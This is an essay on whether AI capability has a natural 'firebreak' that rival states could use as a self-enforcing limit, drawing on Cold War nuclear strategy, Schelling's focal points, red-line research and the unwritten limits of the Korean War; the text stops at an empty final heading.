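# Firebreaks and the absence of natural discontinuities in AI capability

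## What was a firebreak, and why ask for one in AI?

In forestry, a firebreak is a strip of ground without trees or brush, wide enough that a fire reaching it runs out of fuel. In the early 1960s, American defense officials borrowed the word for the gap between conventional and nuclear war. If American and Soviet forces began shooting at each other, both sides could still stop at that gap. They would not need to agree on how many divisions to send or which bridges to bomb, so long as neither used a nuclear weapon. Rival states may now want a similar limit on artificial intelligence (AI), one that each will keep without a court or police force above them, but it is not obvious that AI has such a gap.

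A forest firebreak can be an existing gap, such as a river or a road, or a strip that a crew clears. The nuclear firebreak was partly an existing gap and partly a constructed one. How much it relied on the existing gap matters a good deal for AI, where capability may have no such gap.

### Where the word came from

The best source on the origin of the term "firebreak" is Bernard Brodie, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, Brodie (1965) credited the first use he knew of to Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official. He wrote that a speech Enthoven gave at a Loyola University forum in Los Angeles on February 10, 1963, had won particular attention. Brodie did not date the first use, so the term may be somewhat older than the speech.

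The idea is certainly older. Brodie pointed out that in 1959 he had written of "the vast watershed of difference" between using and not using nuclear weapons. Watts (2013), in *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks and the Nuclear Taboo*, goes back further, to a 1946 passage in which Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of the armed forces had been to win wars, but from then on must be to avert them. That is a claim about what nuclear weapons are good for. The word "firebreak" added the idea that two armies already at war might both halt at a particular point.

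Officials were using the related word "threshold" by 1961. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a guide to US diplomatic documents, the Kennedy White House that year approved a draft military policy's emphasis on "flexible response", meaning a first response short of nuclear weapons. The White House also wanted the drafters to consider raising the threshold of nuclear response further.

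Enthoven was an economist, and Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Alain Enthoven, 1986* (1986) lists him as the first US assistant secretary of defense for systems analysis, from 1965 to 1969. His work for Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, helps explain why the firebreak appealed to the Pentagon at the time. A firebreak is of little use to a side that expects to lose before reaching it. Enthoven told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that American strategy in the 1950s rested on the beliefs that the United States was overwhelmingly superior in nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union and its allies were overwhelmingly superior in conventional forces. Anyone who held both beliefs would expect NATO to use nuclear weapons early.

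His analysts rechecked the numbers. The Soviet army had about two million men and the American army about one million, yet the standard comparisons showed about 175 Soviet divisions against 16, partly because a Soviet division was less than half the size of an American one. When the analysts counted men, guns and tanks instead, they found that the two alliances had about the same number of soldiers in the center of Europe. But the Western armies lacked readiness. Enthoven recalled that the British did not want to give their army in Germany more than about three days of ammunition. Denis Healey, the British defense minister, told him that more would be pointless because the war would be over in three days. Enthoven replied that it certainly would be if they had only three days of ammunition. He wanted at least three months' worth, perhaps six.

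The difference between nuclear and conventional weapons may have been obvious, but a government that wanted to stop at that firebreak had to pay for the conventional forces that would let it stop there.

### What its advocates believed, and Brodie's objection

Brodie agreed that nuclear weapons differed from others in kind as well as degree. He thought that treating the atomic bomb as just another weapon overlooked a difference that people nearly everywhere were bound to hold to, "however arbitrary" it might be. But the advocates also wanted to promote the distinction, at home and abroad, as the only practicable basis for keeping a war limited.

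Brodie tried to set out what the keener advocates of a firebreak must be assuming, while admitting that they would not put it this way themselves. They would have to believe that both sides would readily outbid each other in violence up to the nuclear limit, then stop there, more or less equally grateful for it. They would also have to believe that the limit would hold better after a great deal of conventional fighting than if it came early. Brodie doubted all of this, especially the last part. He thought it put too much faith in a mechanical barrier and too little in what each side wanted and feared.

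Brodie also saw that for the theory to work, the enemy "must believe in it too." He suspected that the advocates hoped Moscow would hear their arguments. In 1965 Soviet military writers still seemed to reject the idea, which Brodie considered fortunate. In his view, Soviet leaders backed down so quickly in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis because they thought any fighting with the United States would be extremely dangerous. Had they believed in a firebreak, they might have let the crisis get much worse before backing down. He also reported the advocates' reply that Soviet disbelief might help prevent a war but would make one far more dangerous if it began.

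The disagreement is about the nuclear case, but the worry behind it applies more widely, because people can treat a clear limit as permission for everything short of it.

The word caught on anyway. In May 1966 the U.S. Naval Institute published an article that listed the "conventional-nuclear firebreak" among the standing issues of the American debate. According to the article, some analysts considered low-yield nuclear weapons (those with a small explosive force, usually a few kilotons or less) proper tools of limited war, while others thought the firebreak worth preserving if at all possible. Later writers used the term more broadly. Watts quotes the strategist Herman Kahn on the "very large and very clear" firebreaks between nuclear and conventional war, and adds that Kahn saw others within nuclear war, such as sparing cities. Watts calls a firebreak "wide" when a country's leaders are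 very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. By that definition, a firebreak can narrow because a government becomes more willing to move from conventional to nuclear weapons, even if the two kinds of weapon remain as different as before.

Rivals may also put the firebreak in different places. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Nuclear Escalation Scenarios* (2026), an opinion essay that uses "firebreak" and "nuclear threshold" interchangeably, says that American doctrine has always placed it between conventional weapons and nuclear weapons of any size, while under Russian doctrine using a short-range nuclear weapon does not necessarily cross it. If that is right, a Russian commander could use such a weapon without believing he had crossed the firebreak, and an American commander would think he had.

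Still, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is why people look to the nuclear case for guidance. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Schelling (2005) recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals, and that nobody seemed to find this exaggerated. Schelling left open whether the outcome was an achievement or good luck. That doubt applies to any lesson for AI, because if the line against nuclear use held by luck, it is a poor model for a line in AI.

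### Thresholds, bright lines and focal points

Arguments about such limits use a handful of terms that are easy to run together.

A threshold is any point at which a rule or a response should begin. A bright line is a limit that both sides would agree has or hasn't been crossed. A school that sends children home when their temperature reaches 38 degrees Celsius has a threshold, but it may not have a bright line, because the school nurse might read 38.1 and the child's father 37.8 at home. "No dogs in the shop" is a bright line, because the shopkeeper and the customer can both see whether a dog is there.

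A focal point is an option that people converge on without communicating, because it stands out to each of them and each knows that it stands out to the others. If two friends lose each other at a fair and neither has a phone, both will probably walk back to the main gate. They would choose it for its salience, meaning how much it stands out, even though it may not be the most convenient place to meet.

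In tacit bargaining, people reach and keep a limit through their conduct and what they expect of each other, without an explicit agreement. Suppose a pianist stops playing at ten each night, and after a while the man next door no longer drills before eight in the morning, though neither has mentioned it. If he starts drilling at six again, he can expect to hear the piano at midnight. Schelling saw reprisals in war in much the same way. In a passage reproduced in the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he treats a reprisal as something a country would have withheld if the other had kept the bargain.

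A self-enforcing limit is one that each side keeps without an outside enforcer, because the other side's response would make breaking it a net loss. For example, two bakers on the same street might both close on Sundays. If one opens, she takes an extra $300 that day. The other then starts opening on Sundays too, the extra trade disappears, and each has lost a day off that she values at $50 a week. After six weeks the loss has cancelled the gain, so a baker who expects to be in business for years does better to stay closed. But this depends on the second baker noticing. If the understanding had been "no serious baking on Sundays", neither could be sure when the other had broken it, and the threat to respond would be a much weaker deterrent. People who want self-enforcing limits therefore often look for bright lines.

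### What there is to measure in AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, translating a contract and answering a question about chemistry. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because better ones appear.

A model's capability level is how much it can do, as measured by tests, regardless of what people use it for. Evaluators measure it as a number on a scale. They can run the model on a set of tasks and report how many it completes, or sort the tasks by how long a skilled person needs for each and find the length at which the model starts to fail about half the time.

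That number also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model that solves 40 problems out of 100 when someone simply asks it might solve 55 if it can run code and check its own work. A low score may therefore mean that the model cannot do something, or only that nobody has yet found a way to get it to. Two governments could test the same system in good faith and get different results.

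This is a practical matter for the United States and China in late 2026. Companies in those two countries build nearly all frontier models, and each government has reason to fear that the other will not hold back if it does. The two governments have discussed AI this year, but any limit they agreed on would have to last without a higher authority to enforce it.

### The argument

The case for thinking that AI has no firebreak runs as follows.

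1. Rivals with no enforcer above them need a line that both can see. The support for this lies in the reasons why yes-or-no limits are easier to keep than limits of degree, and in how the two sides in the Korean War kept limits that nobody had written down.
2. Such lines sit at breaks in kind, as between nuclear and conventional weapons. Low-yield nuclear weapons are a test of this, because they brought the two kinds closer together in size. Cyber conflict is another, because no line has settled there between espionage and attack. If governments can create a line where the technology supplies none, this step is too strong.
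3. AI improves by degrees. Here the question is whether capability has in fact advanced smoothly or in jumps, and what use a jump would be if people saw it only after it had happened.
4. So AI offers no such line. Anyone who disagrees has to find one, or a substitute. The candidates are artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field) as a treaty threshold, a limit on acts in place of capability, and a ladder of many graded steps.

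If AI has no natural gap, it follows that AI has no stable line only if a stable line needs such a gap. If a gap merely helps, its absence shows only that AI is a harder case than nuclear weapons. The Cold War writers do not settle whether a gap is necessary. Brodie was willing to call the nuclear distinction arbitrary but still expected the world to insist on it. The encyclopedia article *Limited War* attributes the doctrine of limited war partly to a belief that people must carefully contrive the limits on a war rather than rely on inherent ones. However, the people contriving the nuclear limit had a considerable advantage, because a nuclear explosion is hard to mistake for something else.

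The claim that AI improves by degrees is about capability, and some decisions about how states use AI may still be yes-or-no. For example, a government either has or has not handed a nuclear launch decision to a machine, however gradually the machine improved. A rival might not be able to find out which, however.

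## Why are yes-or-no limits easier to keep than limits of degree?

The armies that fought each other in Europe in the Second World War had poison gas but did not use it on the battlefield. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) asked what other rule they could have reached without talking to each other, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only in defense, or only after a warning. He thought that some such rules might have made sense, and that many might have been more even-handed than a complete ban. But allowing some gas raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, and a general could not know whether the enemy had the same answers in mind. A complete ban avoids these questions. A side that guessed wrong and used a little gas, believing this was within the rules, might have ended the chance of having any rules.

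The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already outlawed chemical weapons in war, and the European countries involved had signed it. Schelling (1966) argues in *Arms and Influence* that the treaty explains little of their restraint. It gave the two sides a rule they could keep if they chose to, and they kept it because they feared retaliation with gas.

The armies may have refrained from using gas because it had little military value. A reader commenting on the extracts from that book on Isegoria points out that gas shells were useful only in certain conditions, and that an artillery commander would usually rather have another crate of high explosive. If so, the armies gave up little by not using gas, and the case is weaker evidence for the power of a clear line.

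### Why zero and borders attract agreement

Schelling tested his ideas on a sample of people he admitted was unscientific. In one problem, two commanders each had to draw a line on a map and send troops to hold it, without communicating. The troops would end up fighting if the lines overlapped or left much of a gap. The map showed a river. Of the 22 people who played one commander, 14 drew their line along it, and so did 14 of those who played the other. The 15 people who avoided the river drew 14 different lines. Some of those lines may have divided the land more fairly, but almost none of them matched anyone else's.

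Similar reasoning explains why it is hard to move a limit by just a little. Schelling wrote that someone who has been demanding 60 percent can plausibly drop to 50 and stop there, but if he drops to 49, the other side will assume that he is going to keep sliding. He can defend 50 by asking, "If not here, where?", but he has no good answer to that question at 49.

A limit of zero is easier to keep than any other limit for almost anything that people can count. In a passage on Isegoria, Schelling imagines a government that allows itself ten nuclear weapons in a war. Each further use would be almost as easy to justify as the last, so the government would have no clear reason to stop at ten rather than eleven, twenty or a hundred, or to bomb an airfield but not a bridge.

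Borders can work in a similar way, even where the land is the same on both sides. Schelling pointed out that the land a hundred miles north of the Soviet–Iranian border differed little from the land a hundred miles south of it. But if Western troops had crossed that border, there would have been no obvious next place for them to stop. If Soviet leaders had answered with only slightly more force, they would have been accepting that their territory was open to a gradually widening war. They therefore had a reason to respond dramatically to an advance of even a few miles, and Western leaders could foresee this.

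So the lack of a second line helps protect the first. It also makes a breach more dangerous, because the two sides would have to find a new limit in the middle of a war, having just seen the old one fail.

Differences in kind can serve the same purpose as borders. When the United States supported the French war in Indochina, it sent equipment but no combat troops. Schelling thought that it could have added air support and made clear that it was stopping there. But a government that sends some ground troops has no comparable way to show how many more it will send. Schelling accepted that soldiers and equipment are partly interchangeable, so an economist might see no military sense in the distinction. He thought that tradition mattered more than military logic here, because each side was watching for a change that it would have to respond to.

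In his account, a limit gets its authority from what each side expects of the other. The limit usually has to correspond to something that sets it apart from the alternatives, such as a river or a type of weapon, but in some of his experiments an option stood out only because someone had suggested it. In one, two players had to pick the same letter out of five, and one of them managed to propose R before the organizer stopped them from talking. Of the nine players who had heard the proposal, eight chose R. In another, the loser and the finder of $16 had to agree on a reward, and a mediator suggested about $5 to each of them separately. All 15 people who played the game accepted it.

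Detail can also make a limit harder to recognize. Schelling asked people to imagine that they and a partner had incomes of $100 and $150 and had to share a tax bill of $25 without discussing it. Of 16 people, 12 chose to divide it in proportion to income, as $10 and $15. When he added information about family size and spending habits, most people split the bill equally instead. A limit on AI that combined several measurements might have the same weakness. Even if each measurement were sensible, the two sides could be unsure which one mattered.

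Limits of degree are still possible. Schelling wrote in another passage on Isegoria that negotiators with ample time and legal resources could have put a line across Korea almost anywhere. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. No natural boundary separates 1,550 warheads from 1,600, but the treaty came with counting rules and inspections. A limit of degree needs such rules and checks, so rivals who will not accept inspectors have a strong reason to look for a limit that needs fewer of them.

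### What a blurred line does to the threat behind it

Schelling's letter and map games ended once the players had chosen, but rivals who have settled on a limit still have to keep to it year after year. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows how much their restraint depends on whether one side responds when the other breaches the limit.

In each round, two sides choose whether to hold back or go ahead. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of R. If only one goes ahead, it gets T, the temptation payoff, which is higher than R, and the other side gets the lowest payoff of all. If both go ahead, each gets P, which is lower than R. In a single round, each side does better by going ahead, whatever the other does. Repetition can change this, as it did for the two bakers who closed on Sundays.

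Suppose that each side holds back until it catches the other going ahead, and from then on goes ahead itself in every round. Let q be the chance that it catches a breach in the round when the breach happens. Let d be the discount factor, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. Going ahead once brings an immediate gain of T − R. With probability q, it also costs R − P in every later round, and the present value of those later losses is (R − P) × d/(1 − d). Holding back is therefore at least as good as going ahead if

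q(R − P) × d/(1 − d) ≥ T − R,

which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + q(R − P)).

The condition is the same for a side that plans to go ahead in every round until the other catches it.

Suppose T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. If the other side is certain to catch a breach, q is 1 and d must be at least 2/(2 + 2), or 0.5. Even a government that valued next year only half as much as this year would keep the limit. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, d must be at least 2/(2 + 0.2), or about 0.91.

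The discount factor also has to allow for the possibility that there will be no next round. A government that cares about the future as much as the present, but sees a 15 percent chance each year that the race will end for good, would have a discount factor of 0.85. That is high enough if the other side is certain to catch a breach, but too low if the chance is one in ten. A smaller temptation lowers the discount factor needed. If T were only 3.2, as it might be for a weapon like gas that armies did not much want, a discount factor of 0.5 would be enough even with a one-in-ten chance of being caught.

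In practice, q is the chance that the rival sees the act, judges it to be a breach and does something about it. A blurred line can lower that chance even if the rival sees everything. The LessWrong post *Thomas Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* quotes a passage that suggests why. Suppose a country has threatened to punish a rival for going beyond some limit but has not defined the limit carefully. When it has to decide whether the threat applies, both countries would rather avoid the punishment, and the vague wording lets them agree that nobody has quite crossed the line.

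This is also why small steps are tempting when a line is blurred. Divide the breach into ten steps, each worth a tenth of the gain, or 0.2. At a bright line, a small crossing is as obvious as a large one, so q is still 1. If the response is also the same, the required discount factor falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 2), or about 0.09. Almost any government would hold back, because it would be risking the whole bargain for very little. At a blurred line, a step that small might have only a 1% chance of bringing a response. The required discount factor is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02), or about 0.91 again. A government impatient enough to take the first step has the same reason to take the second.

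Anne-Marie Slaughter, in her introduction to a later edition of *Arms and Influence*, retells Schelling's story of a child told to stay out of the water. He puts his feet in and says he is not "in" it. If his parents accept this, they are soon calling to him not to swim out of sight.

A blurred line can also cause false alarms, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the bargain has a 10 percent chance of collapsing in a round when one side breaks it, and a 5 percent chance when neither does. With the original payoffs, the required discount factor rises to exactly 1, so no side that discounts the future at all would hold back. Keeping the bargain would make it only a little safer, and it would probably not last long anyway.

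These figures are illustrative and depend on strong assumptions. The two sides have the same fixed payoffs, there is no known last round, neither side can infer from its own losses that the other has broken the limit, and a response never ends once it begins. Real governments might forgive a breach after a few years, which would weaken the threat but make an honest mistake less disastrous. The most doubtful assumption for AI is that the injured side can still respond effectively. If a single breach gave one country a permanent lead, detecting the breach afterwards would not restore the old balance.

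### When the limit suits one side better

Schelling thought that rivals would often have to accept a limit that favored one of them, because it might be the only limit that both could find. His own figures suggest that people find it harder to settle on the same choice when it favors one of them. When people only had to match a partner, 36 of 42 chose heads over tails, so two people picked at random would match about 75 percent of the time. In another version, a match on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and a match on tails reversed the payments. Most people still chose heads, including 16 of the 22 in one role and 15 of the 22 in the other. Those numbers imply a match about 58 percent of the time, against 50 percent for tossing coins, though Schelling called the result substantially better than chance.

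Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested the effect of unequal payoffs. In one set of games, two players each chose X or Y and earned money only if they matched. When a match on either letter paid both players $5, 76 percent of them chose X, which implies a match rate of 64 percent. When a match on X instead paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, and a match on Y reversed the amounts, the match rate fell to 38 percent, which is worse than tossing coins. Most players had chosen the letter that paid their partner more, perhaps because they expected the partner to insist on it. With gaps of $1 and $5, more players chose the letter that paid them more, and the match rate was still below 50 percent.

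Another set of games used Chicago skyscrapers in place of letters. The instructions, which Crawford and colleagues published in a web appendix, asked people only to imagine playing with a University of Chicago student, so careless answers had no consequences for them. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the size of the stakes and found that larger stakes helped players match when the payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal.

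These experiments are a hard test for focal points because the players had only two options. Someone who disliked X had one obvious alternative, while a commander in Schelling's map game who disliked the river had countless alternatives and no reason to expect the other commander to choose the same one. Unequal payoffs therefore probably disrupt coordination most when two limits are about equally prominent and each suits a different side. Governments can also talk to each other, which the players could not. But if a ten-cent difference can prevent strangers from coordinating, a limit that preserves one country's lead in AI will need more than prominence to hold.

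### Which red lines do rivals test?

Governments often declare red lines, points past which they will respond to a rival's actions. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that rivals can defeat a red line by looking for something to take that does not quite cross it, without having to win a contest of nerves.

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, defines a fait accompli as a limited gain that a state takes without permission, hoping that the other side will give way rather than escalate. He illustrates it with an armed robber, who could shoot a man and take his wallet or demand the wallet at gunpoint. The fait accompli is a third option, in which the robber just grabs the wallet and bets that the man will not attack him to get it back.

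Altman argues that a red line is especially vulnerable to this if it has any of four weaknesses. It may be arbitrary, like a limit of 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, since 301 kilograms is hardly different. It may be imprecise, like a ban on "serious" nuclear research. It may be incomplete, so that a rival can reach the same goal another way, as when a country barred from enriching uranium makes plutonium instead. Or it may be unverifiable, as when the work goes on in a building that no outsider can enter.

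His two main cases are the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In Berlin, the Soviet Union closed the land routes to the western part of the city without attacking the Western garrisons. The Western powers then flew supplies in, so Soviet leaders had to either let the planes through or shoot them down. Each side had acted in a way that left the other to fire the first shot. In Cuba, President Kennedy publicly warned against deploying offensive missiles, and the Soviet Union shipped them in secret.

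Altman also collected data on every land grab by fait accompli since 1918. He found that two-thirds targeted a gray area, such as an island between two countries or a border with an uncertain course. He also found that states gained territory by fait accompli far more often than by threatening a neighbor into giving it up. Of the 36 island grabs he counted, only one, Argentina's seizure of the Falklands, led to a war.

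The two-thirds figure covers only actual land grabs, so we can't tell from it how many others a clear border prevented. But unclear borders and awkwardly placed islands are presumably a small share of the world's frontiers, and they account for most of the grabs. The island figures are harder to interpret. Countries may have chosen not to fight because the line was unclear, or because many of the islands were too small to be worth a war.

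A clear line is not enough by itself. Altman calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and prefers tripwires, meaning troops stationed where an attacker would have to fight them. He cites the Western garrisons in Berlin as a precedent, but adds that sending such troops can provoke a rival. Altman and Powers (2022) warn in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a red line.

Western aid to Ukraine shows how a series of steps can weaken a limit. According to an opinion article in The Nation (2024), Ukraine's supporters had crossed many perceived Russian red lines in two and a half years, and had supplied tanks, F-16 aircraft and longer-range missiles. Western commentators may have imagined some of those lines. Still, the supporters did not openly send their own troops to fight. Schelling had seen the same distinction between supplying equipment and sending people in Indochina.

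Some governments may prefer to keep a limit vague. Schelling noted that Soviet leaders might refuse to discuss limits on nuclear war in advance, because an American president who doubted that limits would hold would be slower to start such a war. A country that is behind in AI might likewise refuse to discuss a limit in advance if it thought that fear of an unlimited race restrained the leading country.

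### Four tests for a line

A limit on AI that rivals could keep without an enforcer would ideally pass four tests.

1. **It is a yes-or-no matter.** The line is bright enough that a small crossing would bring the same response as a large one.
2. **The rival can see a crossing.** A government may know perfectly well whether it has broken a rule inside its own data center, but the rule will deter it only if others have a good chance of finding out. They also need to avoid too many false alarms.
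3. **It is symmetric.** Keeping it costs each side about the same. This is the softest of the tests, since people sometimes accept an unfavorable line when they can find no other.
4. **It comes before the danger.** A side that discovers a breach must still have time to respond, and its response must still be able to make the breach a net loss.

These tests can conflict. Altman and Miller list several places where a government could draw a red line against a country seeking nuclear weapons, including enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing one. A test explosion is a yes-or-no event that other countries can usually detect from far away, but by then the country already has a working bomb. A line at enrichment would leave more time to respond, but the two sides could argue about how much enrichment, and to what percentage, was too much.

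## How did limits hold in the Korean War without being written down?

The Korean War began on June 25, 1950, when communist North Korea invaded South Korea. A United Nations (UN) force led by the United States fought for the South, and from October China fought for the North. The fighting was as fierce as in the world wars, but it stayed within limits. Schelling lists these limits in the extracts on Isegoria. American aircraft did not bomb across the Yalu, the river between North Korea and the Chinese region of Manchuria, and the United States did not use nuclear weapons. The communist side did not attack American bases in Japan, did not bomb South Korea, and fired on ships only from the shore.

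American commanders had their limits in writing, in orders from Washington. What nobody wrote down was a bargain with the enemy.

| Limit | What made it stand out | What was physical about it |
|---|---|---|
| No American bombing beyond the Yalu | It was a national border and a river at once | The river, although it froze in winter |
| No nuclear weapons | "None" is simpler than "some" | The nuclear reaction and its radiation |
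| No attacks on bases in Japan | Japan was a separate country, outside the fighting | The sea |
| No bombing of Pusan or the rest of South Korea | Any serious raid would have been something new | Very little, since the front line moved |
| No attacks on ships at sea | The coast separated the land war from the sea | The water, although shore guns could fire across it |

The list is slightly oversimplified, since North Korean biplanes made small night raids behind UN lines. But the communist air forces never made a major attack on Pusan, the port on which the UN army depended.

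Schelling thought the nuclear limit became established gradually. He wrote that if American leaders had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons in later wars, they would have had a strong case for using them in Korea, even without a military need, to keep people from seeing them as a separate class of weapon.

### The 38th parallel

The 38th parallel, the best-known line in Korea, was the first to fail. It was a line of latitude that divided the two Koreas without regard to hills or rivers. North Korea crossed it in the invasion. According to UC San Diego's timeline of the war, Truman permitted an advance across North Korea on September 27, unless the Chinese resisted, and the UN endorsed the unification of Korea on October 7.

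China's foreign ministry warned that the Chinese people could not "stand idly by" while American forces crossed the parallel on a large scale. According to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, some 80,000 Chinese troops then entered Korea between October 14 and November 1. Their government called them volunteers. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, found the intervention "halfway between" the cases his planners had prepared for, so he was unsure how to respond.

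Schelling thought China entered the war to stop the United States from conquering all of Korea, not to punish it for crossing a line. He saw no sudden change in American conduct that had released China from an obligation to stay out. China mentioned the 38th parallel in its warning but also called the American advance a menace to its security, so the warning fits either reading. Regardless, the parallel did not stop a side that expected to win from advancing.

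The 38th parallel had little military value either. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded the American ground forces in Korea, told his superiors in February 1951 that he could not defend it with the troops he had, according to Korean War Online's *The United Nations Strike Back*.

### The Yalu bridges

On November 5, 1950, General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, ordered his air force to destroy the Korean ends of the bridges over the Yalu. His air commander told Washington about the order roughly three and a half hours before takeoff. Officials in Washington feared that bombs would fall on Manchuria, and they had promised to consult the British government before doing anything that might involve attacks on it. An hour and twenty minutes before takeoff, the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur to postpone all bombing within five miles of the border.

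MacArthur protested that more lives would be lost with every hour of delay, and Truman let him go ahead. The U.S. State Department's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Commander in Chief, Far East*, the telegram that gave permission, allowed him to bomb the Korean end of the bridges but no dams or power plants. The chiefs told him to take extreme care to avoid Manchurian territory and airspace, because China and even the Soviet Union might respond to what they "might well construe as an attack on Manchuria."

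The rule was simple, but following it was dangerous for bomber crews. Only one course let them reach the bridges at the main crossing without flying over China, and the Chinese placed anti-aircraft guns along it. Enemy fighters flew level with the bombers on the Chinese side of the river, then turned in to attack just before the bombs were dropped. By the end of November the bombers had cut four bridges and damaged most of the others, but the river had frozen in many places and enemy engineers were putting up pontoon bridges. The Americans suspended the attacks on December 5.

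The Yalu gave both sides a mark that pilots could see from the air and that both governments already had on their maps. It was a poor physical barrier. An army had crossed it in less than three weeks, a jet could cross it in seconds, and in winter a man could walk over it. Still, the ban on bombing beyond the river did not weaken when the water froze.

### Crossings by chase, by mistake and by stealth

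Soviet-built MiG-15 jet fighters attacked UN aircraft from bases in Manchuria and could escape by flying back over the river. The Joint Chiefs wanted to let American pilots chase them six or eight miles into China. Defense Secretary George Marshall approved, and later testified that Truman and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. When Acheson asked key allies about this "hot pursuit", all of them opposed it, and the United States dropped the idea. Johnson's note in *Memorandum of Conversation* records a French diplomat's objections firsthand. France was most worried that the United States seemed ready to decide without consulting the UN.

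RealClearHistory's *Korean War's Ghost Pilots and Mystery Planes* (2012) describes American pilots who secretly flew across the border anyway to shoot down MiGs, and who sometimes destroyed their gun-camera film afterwards.

Other crossings were accidents. American pilots had mistakenly attacked targets in Manchuria and Siberia at least three times by early November 1950. The most dangerous attack came on October 8, when two pilots strafed an airfield in the Soviet Union. In *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Barbour) to the Secretary of State*, Barbour urged Washington to establish and publish the facts because he suspected that the Soviet government was building up a record of such incidents. On October 19 the United States apologized through the UN, offered to pay for the damage, and announced that it had relieved the air group's commander and was disciplining the pilots.

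The apology shows one way to keep a limit after breaking it. The American government admitted the attack and punished the men responsible, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to treat it as a mistake rather than a new policy. This works only if the offender can bear the consequences of admitting what happened and the other side would rather accept the explanation than use the incident as an excuse to escalate.

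Governments also tried to state the border limit publicly. In November 1950, France proposed a UN resolution declaring the Chinese frontier "inviolate". The Joint Chiefs objected because American forces might have to operate across it. A draft containing that word went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed it. On November 16, Truman said publicly that the United States had "never at any time entertained any intention to carry hostilities into China." Three days earlier, his officials had started asking allies about hot pursuit across the border. The Chinese could hardly have relied on such statements alone.

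### Limits that moved

Washington also set limits inside North Korea, but these didn't last as long. In September 1950, the Joint Chiefs ruled that only Korean ground troops should operate in the provinces along the Chinese and Soviet borders. About a month later, according to Korean War Online, MacArthur removed a similar restriction of his own and ordered his commanders to advance with all their forces.

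The power plants on the Yalu stayed off limits for longer. U.S. State Department records show that in March 1951 the Joint Chiefs refused a request to bomb them, although the air force had argued that bombing them would cut the surplus electricity going to Manchuria. The Joint Chiefs changed their minds in June 1952. The department's *Editorial Note* recounts that the defense secretary, the State Department and the president all approved an attack on the Suiho dam's power plant, and on June 23 UN aircraft bombed it and four other plants. The order still did not authorize attacks on Manchuria or the Soviet Union, and it kept aircraft at least 12 miles from Soviet territory.

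The Suiho attack probably did China more harm than a short chase over the river would have, since Manchuria used the electricity. Yet Washington allowed the attack but not the chase, and the war did not widen. This suggests where the bombs fell mattered more than how much damage they did. But 19 months of fighting separated the two decisions, and by 1952 American leaders had a better idea of what China would tolerate.

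### The Soviet pilots

Soviet and American airmen fought each other for much of the war. *Secret Wars*, by the political scientist Austin Carson, is the fullest account of why this stayed secret, and it argues that both governments were trying to stop the war from growing. According to John Schuessler's review of the book in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, a collection introduced by Goddard (2020), the Soviet Union secretly sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 people to fly fighters or serve in anti-aircraft units. They fought in all the big air battles between late 1950 and the spring of 1953, and by the Soviet count they shot down 1,097 aircraft.

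The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that the Soviet pilots wore Chinese uniforms, flew planes with Chinese markings and had orders to speak Korean over the radio. They could not fly over ground held by UN forces, in case they were shot down and identified. The Americans soon heard them speaking Russian. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* suggests that Stalin probably expected the secret to last.

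In public, the limit on direct fighting between the US and the Soviet Union held. American intelligence analysts described a "de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union in a 1952 estimate held by the US State Department. But The Washington Times (2003) noted that the US Air Force's official history still suggested in 1983 that the first MiG pilots in the war were Chinese. Paul Nitze, who had headed the State Department's planning staff, said the government did not disclose the facts because Americans would have demanded retaliation, and it did not want a war with the Soviet Union (quoted by Korean War Educator).

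Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman's work on how people help each other save face. It describes a "backstage" where rivals can go beyond the limits of a war without setting off public pressure to go further. Carson calls the victim's silence "tacit collusion". In his reply to the reviewers, he adds that a government that sees its rival hiding an intervention can infer that the rival wants to keep the war small.

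Washington knew that Soviet pilots were fighting American pilots and chose not to respond, yet the war stayed inside Korea. This suggests that a limit can hold even if the other side doesn't punish every breach. Washington's silence also let people keep believing in the rule that had been broken. In 1966, Schelling discussed the view that organized combat between American and Soviet soldiers would mean general war. He was writing about infantry, but pilots from the two countries had fought each other for more than two years without that result.

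Silence had a drawback, though. The same 1952 estimate concluded that Soviet leaders almost certainly believed they could commit more air power in the same way without serious risk. The arrangement also depended on Soviet pilots staying over communist-held ground, so that no wreck or prisoner would force public acknowledgment of their role. Schuessler doubts that such secrecy would work when the stakes are higher. In his view, the great powers fought secretly in places like Korea because they could accept losing there, and he would not expect the same in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

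### Why did the limits hold?

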